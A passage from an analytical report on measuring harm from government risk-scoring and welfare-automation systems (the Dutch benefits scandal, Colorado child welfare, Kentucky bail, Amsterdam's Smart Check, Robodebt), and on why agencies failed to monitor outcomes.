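The list of victims also has errors. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. CBS avoided much of this problem by including only parents whose files staff had reviewed in full. A study of the whole list would count parents who were wrongly compensated as exposed, which would move the relative risk closer to 1.

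### A randomised trial in child welfare

Before a child-welfare program launched in a Colorado county, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills planned the comparison they would use to study it. Teams of social workers there decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A machine-learning model gave each report a risk score based on the family's administrative records, but the teams saw the scores for only some reports, chosen at random.

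Grimon and Mills then linked about 4,700 children to hospital records. Children whose team could see the score had about 30% fewer hospital visits for injuries. This is the best evidence in this field that a scoring program prevented harm. But it comes from one county, and serious injuries are rare, so the true effect could be much smaller.

The benefit appeared only in the hospital data. In the agency's own records, teams that saw the scores became less likely to investigate children with high scores and more likely to investigate children with low ones. An analyst with only those records might have concluded that staff were ignoring or misusing the program. Notes from the discussions suggest instead that the score let teams concentrate on details of the report that the model did not have.

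The same teams handled reports with and without scores. If they applied what they learned from the scores to reports without them, the trial would understate the scores' effect. The trial also could not show what would happen if the model decided alone.

### Bail decisions in Kentucky

Since June 2011, a Kentucky law has required judges to consider a risk score when they decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. For low and moderate scores, the law made release without a cash payment the default, but judges could override it. The score came from a checklist with fixed points, so it was not machine learning in the usual sense.

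Megan Stevenson studied more than a million Kentucky criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). When a law began requiring judges to consider risk assessments, their bail decisions changed abruptly, but the share of defendants released rose only a little. Within a few years judges had largely returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and arrests before trial also rose somewhat. The timing of the sudden change is good evidence that the law caused it. The return to old habits is harder to interpret because there was no comparison group and much else could have changed.

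Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial gaps in detention after accounting for regional trends. The invented example below shows why region matters. Before the law, judges in each of two counties release half of all defendants.

| County | White defendants | Black defendants | Released after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 100 | 70% |
| B | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Across both counties, judges now release 63% of white defendants and 53% of Black defendants. This gap of nearly ten points has opened even though each county treats both groups alike.

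In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that this happened to some extent, because judges in whiter counties followed the new default more often. But the same judges were more likely to override it for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Albright and Stevenson reached different conclusions about race partly because Albright looked at the first bail decision and Stevenson looked at detention. A court that monitored only detention could have missed the difference in how judges used the score.

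### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried to avoid another benefits scandal by testing a fraud model, Smart Check, before relying on it. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and *Trouw* published an investigation of the model in June 2025. Smart Check used machine learning to decide which welfare applications needed further review. An early version wrongly flagged immigrants more often than Dutch citizens, so the city adjusted the training data.

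In a 2023 trial on real applications, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it did no better than caseworkers at choosing applications to investigate. The city then dropped the model. The trial measured selection errors and was too short to reveal later debt or illness, but it detected a problem before the city adopted the model. No government appears to have published linked health or income outcomes for a decision system it launched in 2025 or 2026.

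### Whether monitoring would have been faster

| System | In use from | Findings public | Who found them | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | 2005 | 2017–2018 | Parents, ombudsman, journalists, MPs | Strict rules applied by officials; machine learning for selection from 2013 |
| Kentucky bail scores | 2011 | 2018–2019 | Academic researchers | Points checklist |
| MiDAS | 2013 | 2015 | Claimants and lawyers | Simple automation |
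| Robodebt | 2015 | Around the start of 2017 | Recipients and journalists | Simple automation |
| Colorado child-welfare score | Late 2020 | 2022 | Researchers running the trial | Machine learning |
| Smart Check | 2023, trial only | 2023 | The city | Machine learning |

Routine monitoring would have helped most in Michigan, where checking a sample of files or tracking the share of successful appeals could have revealed the problem more than a year earlier. In Australia, people quickly raised the alarm in public, but the government did not act. Counting tribunal rulings would have strengthened the case against Robodebt in 2017, but the department already knew of those rulings.

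Appeals in the Netherlands would have been falsely reassuring. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, so an auditor who applied the courts' interpretation of the law at the time would have approved many of the decisions.

The gap between groups was a much better warning. According to CBS, 71% of affected parents were born abroad or had a parent born abroad, compared with 22% of other claimants. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Bevindingen Inspectie JenV onderzoek naar kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire en jeugdbescherming* (2022) reports that, after adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of being affected were about nine times as high for parents of Turkish origin as for parents of Dutch origin. The tax authority could have asked CBS for a yearly count of stopped benefits by country of origin. A gap this large would have justified reading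 the files, although, as in the mortgage analysis by Dai and colleagues, over-representation would not have proved that the decisions were wrong.

### Why nobody looked

The Dutch authorities could produce figures quickly once someone asked. In June 2020 a newspaper described a mother whose son was taken into care after the tax authority demanded €40,000, but nobody followed it up. A newspaper column on 8 September 2021 prompted questions in parliament, and by 18 October Statistics Netherlands (CBS) had counted 1,115 children removed from affected families. The matched study took less than four months from the day CBS received the list of parents, according to dates in the written answers to the lower house, *Vragen van het lid Omtzigt (Omtzigt) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (Tweede Kamer, 2023).

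The delay occurred partly because agencies counted recovered money as a success. The Australian government had included Robodebt's expected savings in its budget, so a jump in debts at launch made the scheme appear to be working. Agencies' files also had no field for a wrongful debt, so in the tax authority's system, a wrongful demand looked the same as one sent to a family whose income had risen.

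Officials who noticed harm tended to treat it case by case. The royal commission found that deaths may have prompted internal reviews of particular cases, but that neither department reviewed the scheme as a whole, according to AAP's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm*.

The records that could have shown the consequences were also in other organisations. The Dutch parliament had to pass a temporary law before officials could compare tax, child-protection and court data to find affected families and offer them help. The law took effect in July 2023 (Government of the Netherlands, *Targeted support offered to victims of the childcare benefits scandal*, 2023). CBS could link these data for statistics without that law, but it generally does such research at a public body's request, and the tax authority had little reason to request a study of its own mistakes.

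Other consequences may now be impossible to measure. CBS was asked to explore whether it could study how the scandal had affected children's lives, but it ended that work in October 2025. The finance ministry explained in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Jimmy Dijk (SP) aan de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025) that a sound comparison of the children before and after the harm was not possible.
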